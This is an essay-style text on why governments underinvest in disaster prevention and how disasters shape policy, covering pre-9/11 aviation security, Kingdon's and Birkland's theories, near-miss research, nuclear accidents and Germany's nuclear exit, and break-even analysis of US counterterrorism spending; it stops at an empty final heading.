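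Suppose voters think an incumbent has a two-thirds chance of being competent and a challenger has a one-half chance. In places without a hurricane, voters learn nothing new and re-elect every incumbent. In places with one, they see how well the government prepared, keep the competent incumbents and remove the rest. A researcher would find that hurricanes caused a third of incumbents to lose their jobs, even though no voter blamed anyone for the weather. If voters thought an incumbent had only a one-third chance of being competent, the effect would reverse. They would replace every incumbent in places without a hurricane, but in places with one they would re-elect the third who had shown they were competent.

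The older argument that rational voters should ignore disasters relies on a simple equation:

*government performance* = *quality of the official* − *severity of the disaster* + *luck*

Voters who know how severe a disaster was can allow for the damage and judge the official as if the disaster had never happened. This works only if a disaster hurts good and bad officials' results by exactly the same amount. Suppose a good official scores 10 on some performance scale in a calm year and a bad one scores 8, but after a hurricane they score 7 and 1. The gap has grown from 2 to 6, so luck is less likely to hide which official is better. A disaster can also narrow the gap. If investors leave a region after an earthquake regardless of who is in charge, economic results there are a worse guide than usual to who governs well.

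Ashworth and colleagues show only that a fall in the incumbent's vote after a disaster isn't enough to tell whether voters are rational. A researcher would also need to know whether incumbents started out ahead, and whether the disaster made competence easier or harder to see. The same caution applies to studies that find incumbents lose fewer votes after generous relief, which some researchers have taken as evidence that voters are rational. The argument for rational voters seems much stronger for hurricanes than for shark attacks, because a shark attack probably reveals little about a national government's competence.

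The hurricane example is encouraging for prevention only where hurricanes are common, because officials who prepared well can show it when a storm comes. In a place that gets one storm in fifty years, most officials leave office without facing one, and careless officials win re-election as easily as careful ones.

### Who pays and who benefits

Officials have to consider companies as well as voters. Suppose a security rule would cost ten airlines $50 million a year each and give 250 million people protection worth $4 a year each. The rule would cost $500 million a year and provide protection worth $1 billion, so by the expected-value test the government should adopt it. But an airline with $50 million a year at stake has good reason to pay someone to read the draft and argue against it. For a citizen with $4 at stake, even writing a letter would take more time than the protection is worth.

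The people the rule would save also cannot organise or lobby for it, because nobody knows which passengers would have been on the plane a bomber chose. Victims of a past attack and their families know who they are and can campaign together. Prevention is therefore likely to face its best-organised opposition before a disaster and to gain its best-organised support afterwards.

US aviation security before September 2001 shows how this can work. In July 1996, TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing 230 people. Many people suspected terrorism, and President Clinton set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore. The commission sent Clinton 20 anti-terrorism recommendations that September and 11 more in February 1997, and described all 31 as urgent. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, supported the proposals, and the White House promised to monitor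 them closely.

Five days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FAA told the White House that 25 of the 31 security measures were "completed". But according to Pasternak's (2001) *Los Angeles Times* investigation, *FAA, Airlines Stalled Major Security Plans*, the details in the FAA's memo showed that few of the measures were in place and working as planned. The table gives some examples.

| Proposal | Obstacle | Position in September 2001 |
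|---|---|---|
| Match every checked bag to a passenger on board | Airlines predicted long delays | Spot checks only |
| Set standards for companies that screen passengers | Airlines objected to the cost | Rule not yet in force |
| Fingerprint screeners and airline staff with access to secure areas, and check their backgrounds | Airlines objected | Congress had ordered background checks for screeners in 2000, but some companies falsified them |
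| Tighten checks on mail carried by passenger planes | The Postal Service feared that delays would drive customers away | Unresolved |
| Assess weaknesses at every commercial airport | The FAA rejected the recommended method | FAA still refining its own method |
| Give airlines intelligence about suspected terrorists | The FAA had to negotiate with intelligence agencies | Talks continuing |

Airlines had a direct interest in these rules because they, not the government, were responsible for screening passengers. They generally hired private companies that paid the minimum wage, and turnover among screeners at major airports averaged 126% a year in the late 1990s. When the FAA proposed standards for these companies, an Alaska Airlines security manager worried that certified companies would pass the added cost on to airlines. The airlines had also fought background checks for years. After an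 earlier commission recommended the checks in 1990, the airlines' trade association hired William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, to testify against them in Congress.

The airlines' objections had merit, because delaying millions of journeys does real harm. The trade association's head of policy told Pasternak after the attacks that security did no good if it basically stopped the transport network. But the airlines had much more reason to measure the delays than to measure the lives a rule might save.

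Lobbying also explains only part of the delay. Airlines did not oppose using computers to flag suspicious passengers, yet Pasternak found that the FAA was still working on a rule to require it. Congress provided $100 million a year for machines that detect explosives in luggage. Each machine cost $1 million and could examine 225 bags an hour, but investigators found machines checking fewer than 225 a day. The transport secretary was supposed to report publicly on progress every year but did so only once, in 1998. The FAA blamed slow federal rulemaking and the need to protect civil liberties.

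The pressure also weakened over time. After a bomb in a mail parcel started a fire on an American Airlines plane in 1979, the Postal Service and the FAA agreed to screen parcels or hold them for 24 hours before a flight. Postal officials soon found the agreement unworkable, and it collapsed. One of them told the 1990 commission that "as time passed, I guess the threat passed".

### Whether the proposals would have stopped the attacks

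Most of the measures that airlines and regulators blocked probably would not have prevented the attacks, judging by the preliminary findings that investigators presented at the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2004). The Gore commission had focused overwhelmingly on explosives. Matching bags to passengers, for example, protects against someone who checks in a bomb and doesn't board, but the hijackers boarded their flights.

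Computer selection of passengers is the clearest case. Shortly after the attacks, the head of the airlines' trade association said that better use of it might have kept the hijackers off the planes. The 9/11 Commission's staff found that the FAA had required airlines to have such a system since 1998, and that checks before boarding had selected nine of the 19 hijackers. The only consequence was that their checked bags were scanned for explosives or kept off the plane until they had boarded. Some of the nine had checked no bags, so selection had no effect on them. The rules did not require a search of selected passengers or their hand luggage, because the FAA thought the main danger was a bomber who did not intend to die.

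The proposal to share intelligence with airlines was more likely to help. Before the attacks, the FBI was looking for two men with suspected links to Osama bin Laden. Nobody told the airlines, and both men boarded the plane that hit the Pentagon. The FAA's list of people whom airlines had to bar or search had fewer than 20 names, while a State Department watchlist had tens of thousands. The main obstacle was getting government agencies to share secrets, rather than the cost to airlines.

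The public was not demanding more security either. No US airliner had been bombed or hijacked for over a decade. In a poll from the end of the 1990s, 78% of respondents considered poor maintenance a greater threat to airline safety than terrorism. Congress was working on crowded airports and a bill of rights for passengers. Even the explosion that led to the Gore commission turned out to have been caused by fumes in a fuel tank, not terrorism. An official who insisted in 2000 on security measures that made flights slower and more expensive would have been opposing passengers as well as airlines.

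In the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Taleb imagines a legislator who pushes through a law requiring airlines to keep a locked, bulletproof door on every cockpit. The law takes effect on 10 September 2001 and prevents the next day's attacks. Airlines resent the expense, pilots resent the inconvenience, and because no attack happens, the public concludes that the law wasted money. Voters may remove the legislator, who retires believing that the effort was useless and whose obituary does not mention the doors.

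The story shows why an official might not bother. The voters in it cannot tell this legislator from one who imposed an equally expensive rule against a nonexistent threat, so their failure to reward the legislator is not simply ingratitude. Gailmard and Patty's voters face the same difficulty when they look at a levee. Taleb goes too far, though, when he writes that the attacks could not have happened if the risk had been reasonably conceivable the day before. FAA security officials had considered suicide hijackings in the United States since at least March 1998, and the agency had information that associates of bin Laden had been interested in using an aircraft as a weapon. Yet it told airlines and airports in presentations in 2000 and early 2001 that there was "no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction".

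With hindsight, this warning stands out from all the others the FAA had received. Suppose officials face 100 warnings, each with a 1% chance of coming true in the next decade, and could remove each danger for $500 million. On average one warning will come true, but officials can't know in advance which one, and acting on all of them would cost $50 billion. That would be worth paying if each disaster would cost $100 billion, but not if each would cost $20 billion. After a disaster, though, an inquiry will ask why the government refused to spend $500 million to stop it.

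By this standard, the FAA's decision to worry most about explosives was at least defensible. Bombs on aircraft had killed many people, including 270 in the 1988 attack on Pan Am Flight 103, and hijackings had killed far fewer. Other failures are harder to excuse. Government auditors had been publishing reports of serious weaknesses in passenger screening for 20 years, and better screening would have helped against many kinds of attack. The government had already bought the explosives detectors, but they sat idle for most of the day. Officials could have recognized, without foreseeing the plot, that the machines could check more bags.

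Expensive measures are even harder to agree on when people disagree about which warnings to believe. *Preventing Controversial Catastrophes* models groups of citizens who disagree about how likely an economic disaster is. In the model, disagreement lowers demand for costly public prevention by as much as 40%, mainly because people can protect themselves through private insurance and financial markets instead. Support jumps when a disaster occurs, so the government may not adopt a costly policy until then.

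## Which disasters lead to new policy

Most disasters do not produce a new law. A hurricane often brings relief payments and little else, while one oil tanker running aground can lead a legislature to change the rules for a whole industry. Hurricanes usually cost far more than oil spills, so the damage alone does not explain the difference. The policies people were already working on, and how long people stay interested after the disaster, matter more.

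### From an event to a law

The usual starting point is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of US health and transport policy that describes three "streams" that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem for government, perhaps because of a new statistic or a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. When a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, a "policy window" opens and major policy change becomes possible. What Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs" keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem is getting attention.

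A disaster mainly affects the problem stream, meaning which problems policymakers pay attention to. Kingdon's account therefore predicts that even a terrible disaster will change little if nobody has a workable proposal or if the government opposes acting. It also predicts that the law passed after a disaster will often be based on an earlier proposal, and may not fit the disaster well.

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had argued for more than a decade over who should pay for spills, so draft bills already existed. Pictures of dying seabirds made the spill look like the result of careless shipping rather than bad luck, and environmental groups and fishing communities pressed for action. The Oil Pollution Act passed in August 1990 without a vote against it. It made companies liable for more of the cost of a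 spill and required new tankers to have double hulls. If Congress had started drafting only after the spill, it would have had to settle those arguments while public interest was falling.

*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, compares oil spills with earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents. Birkland calls these focusing events, meaning sudden, fairly rare events that are harmful or a sign of worse harm to come, and that the public learns of at about the same time as officials do. Companies and agencies usually know about a slow problem first and can decide how to present it. They have no such head start after a sudden event, so groups that normally have little influence get a hearing. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 drew attention to AI in much the same way, though without an accident.

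Birkland predicts that a disaster will affect policy most where an organised group is ready to use it. He tested this by measuring how congressional attention to a disaster varied with its news coverage, its damage and deaths, how widely it was felt, how many groups spoke up and their attitude to existing policy. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the book, the model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes because earthquakes had "more 'politics'". Seismologists and engineers had spent years pressing for safer buildings and for the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which Congress set up in 1977, but no comparable group pressed for action on hurricanes.

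The slides also show that congressional witnesses who discussed hurricanes talked mostly about relief, whether or not they had a particular storm in mind. Witnesses who discussed earthquakes in general talked mostly about the hazard reduction programme, but those who discussed a particular earthquake talked mostly about relief. So a disaster by itself turns attention to the victims rather than to prevention, which depends on people who were already working on it.

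### Events that almost happened

Experiments give some reason to doubt that near misses, meaning events that could have been disasters but caused little harm, lead to new policy as disasters can. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both quite differently from the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew of an earlier near miss chose riskier options than people who did not.

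Relaxing a little after a storm misses could be sensible. Suppose a family knows nothing about its new town, which is equally likely to be sheltered, so that 20% of hurricane warnings end in damage, or exposed, so that 60% do. At the first warning, the expected chance of damage is 40%. If the storm misses, the chance that the town is sheltered rises to two in three, because a miss is twice as likely in a sheltered town (80%) as in an exposed one (40%). The expected chance of damage at the next warning then falls to about 33%.

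Dillon and Tinsley found that this explanation did not fit well. People who knew of a near miss felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found the same effect with natural hazards. According to Newswise's *Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, participants who had escaped a flood by chance bought less insurance than others, and some bought none, even though the information they had indicated a high risk. Those who had escaped a hurricane were less willing to evacuate. Professional risk analysts and disaster experts behaved like the general public.

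*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. This held for hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. A storm that turned away at the last minute can be seen either way, but it is harder to dismiss if it also brought a tree down on the neighbour's house.

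These experiments mostly used imaginary situations, and behaviour in real storms has been less clear-cut. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a field study from 1996, when many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast later that year. The researchers, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran. A close call can therefore reassure people or alarm them, and those who want it to count as a warning have to explain what nearly went wrong before others conclude that the system worked.

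### How interest fades

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American attention to most domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages.

1. The problem exists and may be at its worst, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that the government can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and would take benefits away from someone, often from millions of people.
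4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about it, and some newer problem reaches the second stage.
5. The problem stays in the background and occasionally attracts attention again.

Downs expected only some problems to follow this path. These typically hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are no longer exciting to watch. Smog illustrates the second condition, because it comes partly from cars that millions of people want to keep driving. Riots illustrate the third, because interest in their causes fell when American television stopped showing them every night.

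The theory implies that a government has only a short time to act. But Downs also thought that agencies and programmes set up during the second stage almost always survive, and that a problem that has been through the cycle keeps getting more attention and effort than one that has not. For example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government founded during the "war on poverty" of the 1960s, was still running programmes after poverty received less news coverage, though with much less money than ending poverty would have taken.

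Downs offered no measurements, but *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak in these changes. Defence had 250 of its 411 changes in the 1940s, and environmental policy had none before the 1960s and two-thirds of its total in the 1970s. The peaks came during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. In five areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare the decades before and after the peak, there were on average 66% more changes afterwards than before.

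That fits Downs's claim that problems do not go back to being ignored, but it is weak evidence for it. The federal government grew for most of these fifty years, so activity would probably have risen in many areas without any cycle. A new organisation is also not the same as a new policy. Peters and Hogwood are more useful on the order of events, which Downs left vague. The plan may be dropped if people discover its costs before the government acts, but afterwards an agency already exists, with staff and clients who will defend it.

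Household insurance shows what happens when no institution keeps a decision in force. Gallagher found that flood insurance take-up rose and fell again when a community flooded a second time. Purchases rose as much after cheap floods as after expensive ones. Take-up also returned to its old level faster in communities that were gaining people than in those losing them. This is further evidence that newcomers account for some of the forgetting, and legislatures and government departments also take in newcomers.

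The time between events seems to matter too. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Gallagher (2014) contrasts floods with local cancer cases. One study found that people who heard news of such cases changed their beliefs about as much as the statistics justified, but those cases all came within three years, while a community's floods come decades apart. As a remedy, he discusses selling insurance for several years at a time, or renewing it automatically, so that people who buy it after a flood stay covered once they have forgotten the flood.

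### How fear can exceed the evidence

A policy window opens when people are frightened, and their fear affects what they ask for. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argued that people with strong emotions focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. A very cautious person might pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900, even though the expected loss is 90 cents. But someone who would also pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of the same loss is treating a risk a hundred times smaller as if it were equally large.

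Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser describe one test of this in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*. In 2001 the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked some people how much they would pay to avoid some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and asked others how much they would pay to avoid the same chance of losing $20. The table gives the median answers.

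| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of money as to avoid a slight chance of one, but those facing a shock paid less than one and a half times as much. Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011) describes a test in which Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked law students at Harvard and the University of Chicago what they would pay to avoid a small risk of cancer. When the cancer was described vividly, students asked about a risk ten times as large were not willing to pay more.

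These choices were again hypothetical, and Sunstein does not say that people ignore probability altogether. Frequent flyers, who would face more of the delay and expense, were willing to accept less of both than other people for a small improvement in airline security. Sunstein also allows that focusing on the worst case may be reasonable when nobody can estimate how likely a danger is. Neglecting probability can also lead people to treat a substantial risk as if it were zero, so the same tendency could help explain both underinvestment before a disaster and overreaction after it.

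Fear can also spread because people keep hearing about a danger, as Kuran and Sunstein (1999) described in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. People judge a danger to be more likely when examples come easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Each public statement about a danger makes it easier to recall, so more people believe in it and say so. Doubters keep quiet to avoid seeming heartless or foolish, and their silence makes the belief look more widely shared than it is.

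A cascade can start even among sensible people. Suppose residents near a waste dump speak one after another at a meeting. Each has a private hint about whether the dump is dangerous, and each hint is right 60% of the time. If the first two residents say the dump is dangerous, the third should agree even if their own hint suggests it is safe, because two hints outweigh one. The same is true of everyone after that, so a hundred people may end up saying the dump is dangerous because of two hints. If the dump is safe, the chance that the first two hints are both wrong is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

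Activists, journalists and officials can start a cascade on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns sometimes do good, for instance by drawing attention to a real danger that experts had neglected. To limit the harm from other campaigns, they proposed giving civil servants more protection from sudden public demands and creating a scientific database on risks that anyone could consult. One of their cases is the explosion of TWA Flight 800, after which a mistaken fear of terrorism led to the Gore commission.

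Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object to Sunstein's general approach. They argue that people who disagree about a risk are often disagreeing about how society should be organised, and that leaving the matter to cost-benefit experts hides this disagreement without settling it. This is a good objection to assuming that people who oppose a technology always misunderstand it. It explains less well why concern jumps in the week after an accident, since people's values do not change that fast.

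### Three nuclear accidents

Accidents at nuclear power plants allow a closer comparison, because their results differed while the technology and the main international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), stayed much the same. The IAEA sets safety standards, and both sides in the Cold War had joined it.

In March 1979, equipment failures and operator mistakes caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. About 140,000 people left the area, although very little radiation escaped. President Carter appointed a commission, and the US regulator tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. By December the industry had set up an institute that inspected plants and let companies compare their records. Other governments asked for information, and the IAEA began offering safety inspections to countries that requested them, but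 no treaty followed.

According to Reason, Sunstein and Zeckhauser think the United States overreacted to this accident, because coal plants built in place of new reactors did far more harm to health. But Birkland found that the nuclear industry's decline had begun earlier. Orders for new reactors had already collapsed in the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. The accident gave utilities another reason to cancel reactors, but some of the coal plants would have been built without it.

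The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. By late September, governments had adopted two binding conventions. One required countries to notify others quickly of an accident that might affect them, and the other set out how they would help each other in an emergency.

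The accident at Fukushima in March 2011 had the same top rating on the international severity scale as Chernobyl. Japan closed its reactors and replaced its regulator, but the international result was a non-binding IAEA action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the treaty on nuclear safety to require countries to improve older reactors. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in 2015 governments settled for a declaration.

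The table compares the accidents on five conditions that might explain when a disaster leads to an international agreement.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serious harm across borders | No | Yes | Very little |
| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ready proposal | No | Yes, IAEA guidelines from 1985 | Not at first |
| Governments willing | Little sign of it | Yes | Not for binding rules |
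| International result | Voluntary inspections | Two binding conventions | Non-binding plan |

A clear cause and an existing institution were present in every case, including those that produced no treaty, so they cannot be enough to produce one. They may still be necessary. Without the IAEA, governments would have had to agree on where to meet and whose experts to trust before discussing anything else. The IAEA guidelines also fit Kingdon's account well. Experts had written them after Three Mile Island as voluntary advice on notification and emergency help, and negotiators could turn them into treaties in a few months.

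The other three conditions all match the results, so we cannot tell from three accidents which of them mattered. Governments may have been willing only because the fallout had reached them. Willingness is also hard to separate from the result, because the clearest evidence that governments were willing is that they signed.

Some conditions may match by chance. A condition that had nothing to do with treaties and was present or absent at random would still have a one-in-eight chance of matching the pattern of no, yes, no. With five such conditions, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (7/8)⁵, or about 49%. With enough conditions, an analyst will nearly always find one that fits.

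The choice of cases adds to the problem, because people tend to remember the accidents that had consequences. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union and released far more radioactivity than Three Mile Island. The Soviet government kept it secret, and no reform followed abroad. Adding Kyshtym to the table would support Birkland's point that the public has to learn about an event, which is easy to overlook when every case on the list is famous. The apparent fit between the 1987 ozone treaty and the five conditions is weak evidence for them, because analysts already had the treaty in mind when they drew up lists like this one.

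A few chosen cases can refute a simple claim, such as that a bad enough accident will always produce a treaty, and can show how one step led to another, as with the guidelines. We cannot use them to estimate how likely the next disaster is to produce an agreement, or how much each condition raises that likelihood. A binding treaty is also not always the most useful result. The Chernobyl conventions deal with what happens after an accident, while the American nuclear industry's institute, which reactor operators around the world copied after Chernobyl, tries to prevent one.

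### Germany's nuclear exit

Every government learned of the Fukushima accident on the same day, but their responses differed. Britain and France kept nuclear power. Germany, which faces no comparable risk from tsunamis, took eight of its 17 reactors out of service within days, and that summer its parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022.

German politics explains much of the difference. Germany had had a large anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s, and in 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law to phase out nuclear power by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years in late 2010, months before Fukushima. A plan to phase out nuclear power was therefore already well known when the accident happened. Merkel's party also faced an election in Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for almost 58 years. It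 lost power there two weeks after the accident, and the state got Germany's first Green premier.

Whether this was an overreaction depends partly on what replaced the reactors. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records to estimate how German power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), they found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version, from 2019, had estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year and a cost of $12 billion.

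France's institute for nuclear safety has estimated that a major accident there would cost about €430 billion. If an accident in Germany would cost the same, closing the reactors, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, was worth it only if their yearly chance of an accident was at least 0.7% (3 ÷ 430) to 1.9% (8 ÷ 430). By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl, or one every 7,250 reactor-years. At that rate, the ten German reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017 would have had a combined yearly chance of about 0.14%. Closing them therefore prevented about €0.6 billion a year in expected harm and cost at least five times as much.

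Fukushima is one of those two accidents, so a year earlier the same calculation would have given half the risk. Germans were right to be more worried than before, and Merkel argued that if this could happen in a country as technically advanced as Japan, it could happen elsewhere. But doubling the estimated risk was not nearly enough to justify the cost.

The least reliable number in the calculation is probably the cost of an accident. A 2011 study for Germany's renewable energy federation put it at about €6 trillion, which would raise the expected harm averted to more than €8 billion a year and justify the closures. The federation's members stood to gain from a nuclear exit, and €6 trillion looks more like the cost of a worst case than of an average accident. Still, a densely populated country could suffer much more than Japan, where the wind blew most of the radioactive material out to sea.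 On the other hand, German reactors may have been safer than the world average, which includes Soviet designs.

The 1,100 deaths are also an estimate. Nobody can identify the people who died, and the number depends on how harmful researchers believe small amounts of soot and other pollutants to be. Supporters of the exit argue that it sped up the building of wind and solar power. If so, a calculation that assumes the same growth without the exit overstates its cost. They also point to nuclear waste, for which Germany still has no permanent storage site. Kahan and colleagues would add that many Germans objected to nuclear power for reasons that the estimated cost of accidents doesn't include.

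The main result still holds unless an accident would cost several times the French estimate or the pollution did much less harm than the economists calculated. On the best available numbers, closing working reactors before coal plants cost more than it saved. It is harder to say how much of that loss came from reacting to Fukushima. The decision looks like a sudden reversal of the 2010 extension, but apart from bringing some closures forward, it restored the schedule in the 2002 law, which Germany had chosen without any recent disaster. The government stuck to the plan long after Fukushima had left the news, and delayed closing the last three reactors by only three and a half months when Russia cut off gas supplies in 2022.

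## Security spending and law after 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, members of the terrorist group al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners in the United States and killed 2,977 people. The US government responded with new laws, a new department and two long wars. Enough of the cost is on record for analysts to estimate how many attacks the response would have to prevent to be worth the money.

### New agencies, new powers and two wars

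Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks. It gave investigators wider powers to tap phones, demand business records and share intelligence. That November Congress also created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over passenger screening from the private companies that airlines had hired. In 2003 the government merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person (Goitein, 2026). American troops invaded Afghanistan in October 2001 and Iraq in March 2003.

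The Department of Homeland Security had about $31 billion in its first full year, and the government spent roughly $1.4 trillion through it between 2003 and 2025, according to The Center Square's *25 years after 9/11* (2026). For 2027 the administration has asked for $118.4 billion. Much of that has little to do with terrorism, as the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) shows. The department also runs the Coast Guard, immigration enforcement and FEMA, and $28.4 billion of the request is for the disaster relief fund, the most any administration has sought for it in a yearly budget. The Office of Management and Budget's summary puts the request at $63 billion, which excludes disaster relief, about $8 billion that fees would cover, and $19 billion of mandatory spending. None of these figures includes the $191 billion that Congress gave the department in a separate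 law in 2025.

The TSA would get $11.7 billion, or $6.1 billion after fees, under a plan described in testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026). The plan would also start to return airport screening to private companies, 25 years after the government took it over.

### How many attacks would justify the cost

The department does so many other things that its budget is a poor measure of what the United States spends on preventing terrorism. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that domestic counterterrorism cost about $25 billion a year before the attacks, and that a decade later annual spending was $75 billion higher. The increase consisted of $50 billion in federal spending on homeland security, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion from states and cities.

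They then applied break-even analysis, which needs no estimate of the chance of an attack:

*attacks needed per year* = *yearly cost* / (*loss per attack* × *share of the risk removed*)

The Boston Marathon bombing in 2013 killed three people and injured hundreds. Mueller and Stewart put the damage at about $500 million, including the business the city lost during a four-day manhunt. If the extra spending removes half the risk, it breaks even at $75 billion / ($500 million × 0.5), or 300 such attacks a year. The table gives their results for other kinds of attack.

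| Kind of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 |
| Boston bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 (three every four years) |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 0.15 (one in about 7 years) |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 0.03 (one in about 33 years) |

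Mueller and Stewart assumed that the security of 2001 and a more watchful public together remove 45% of the risk, and that the new spending removes another 50%. If 300 attacks the size of the Boston bombing would succeed each year with no protection at all, the first two would stop 135 and the new spending would stop 150. The remaining 15 would still succeed, which is more than one a month.

In the twelve years after September 2001, 54 cases became known in which Islamist extremists planned or carried out violence in the United States, and the attackers killed 19 people. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase in security spending was probably too large.

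In an earlier article, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) calculated that the same $75 billion in spending would break even only if there would otherwise be 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day, like the car bombing attempted in Times Square in 2010. But they assumed that each attack would do only $100 million of damage and that the new spending removed 45% of the risk ($75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45)).

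By 2014 they thought a Times Square bomb would have cost about as much as the Boston bombing. Multiplying the loss by five cuts the number of attacks needed to justify the spending from 1,667 to 333, and raising the share of risk removed to 50% lowers it to 300. Almost all of the drop comes from a new guess about the damage one car bomb would do. The new measures would have to stop only 45% of the 1,667 attacks, or 750, although the 2011 article is worded as if they would have to stop them all. At $100 million each, 750 attacks would cost $75 billion.

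### Rare extremes and cheap doors

No country faces only one kind of attack. If the United States, without any security, would suffer a London-size attack every year, a repeat of 11 September every ten years and a nuclear explosion in New York every 200 years, the expected annual loss would be $50 billion. The London-size attacks would account for $5 billion of this, the repeats of 11 September for $20 billion and the nuclear explosions for $25 billion. Halving the total would save $25 billion a year, a third of the $75 billion the measures cost. If the nuclear explosion would happen every 40 years instead, the expected loss would be $150 billion a year, and halving it would exactly cover the cost.

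Whether the extra spending was worthwhile therefore depends heavily on the chance of a catastrophic attack, which nobody can measure. In 2004 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison put the chance that terrorists would detonate a nuclear bomb in the United States within ten years at more than 50%, as Daniel Byman recalls in a chapter of *25 Years After 9/11*, edited by Clarke and Broekaert (2026). That is about one chance in 15 each year, and at that rate the extra spending would have been well worth the money. Mueller and Stewart think the chance is very small.

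Their better reply is that fear of a nuclear bomb justifies spending on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists, but most of the $75 billion went on other things. Guards and luggage scanners are unlikely to halve the risk of a nuclear explosion. If the spending removed only 10% of that risk, a nuclear bomb would have to go off at Grand Central about once every seven years to justify it. The possibility of a nuclear attack is therefore a strong argument for some programmes, but not for the whole budget.

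Other objections make little difference to the result. A study for the Department of Homeland Security, for example, suggested valuing a death from terrorism at twice the usual figure because people dread it more. But lost lives account for only about $20 billion of the $200 billion that Mueller and Stewart attribute to the 2001 attacks, and most of the rest is economic disruption. Doubling the value of those lives raises the loss to $220 billion, which lowers the break-even rate from 0.75 to 0.68 attacks a year.

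Break-even analysis is more useful for single measures, and some easily justify their cost. Mueller and Stewart count hardened cockpit doors among these. If the doors cost $100 million a year (an illustrative figure) and halved the chance of another attack like that of 11 September, they would pay for themselves even if one would otherwise happen only once in a thousand years. The FBI's counterterrorism work cost about $3 billion a year. If it removed 90% of the risk, it would break even if an attack on the scale of 2001 would otherwise happen every 60 years, a rate they accept that some people will find plausible. They are much more critical of air marshals and full-body scanners, which together cost nearly as much as the FBI's work and, in their view, reduce the risk by a negligible amount.

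The government rarely made such comparisons itself. When auditors asked the department to weigh the costs and benefits of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States, it agreed that a study would be useful but said that doing one would strain its resources. Mueller and Stewart describe how it also ranked possible targets by adding a score of up to 80 for a target's vulnerability and importance to a score of up to 20 for how likely terrorists were to attack it. A target that nobody would attack could therefore score 80 out of 100, though it would have scored zero if the two numbers had been multiplied.

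### What the absence of another attack shows

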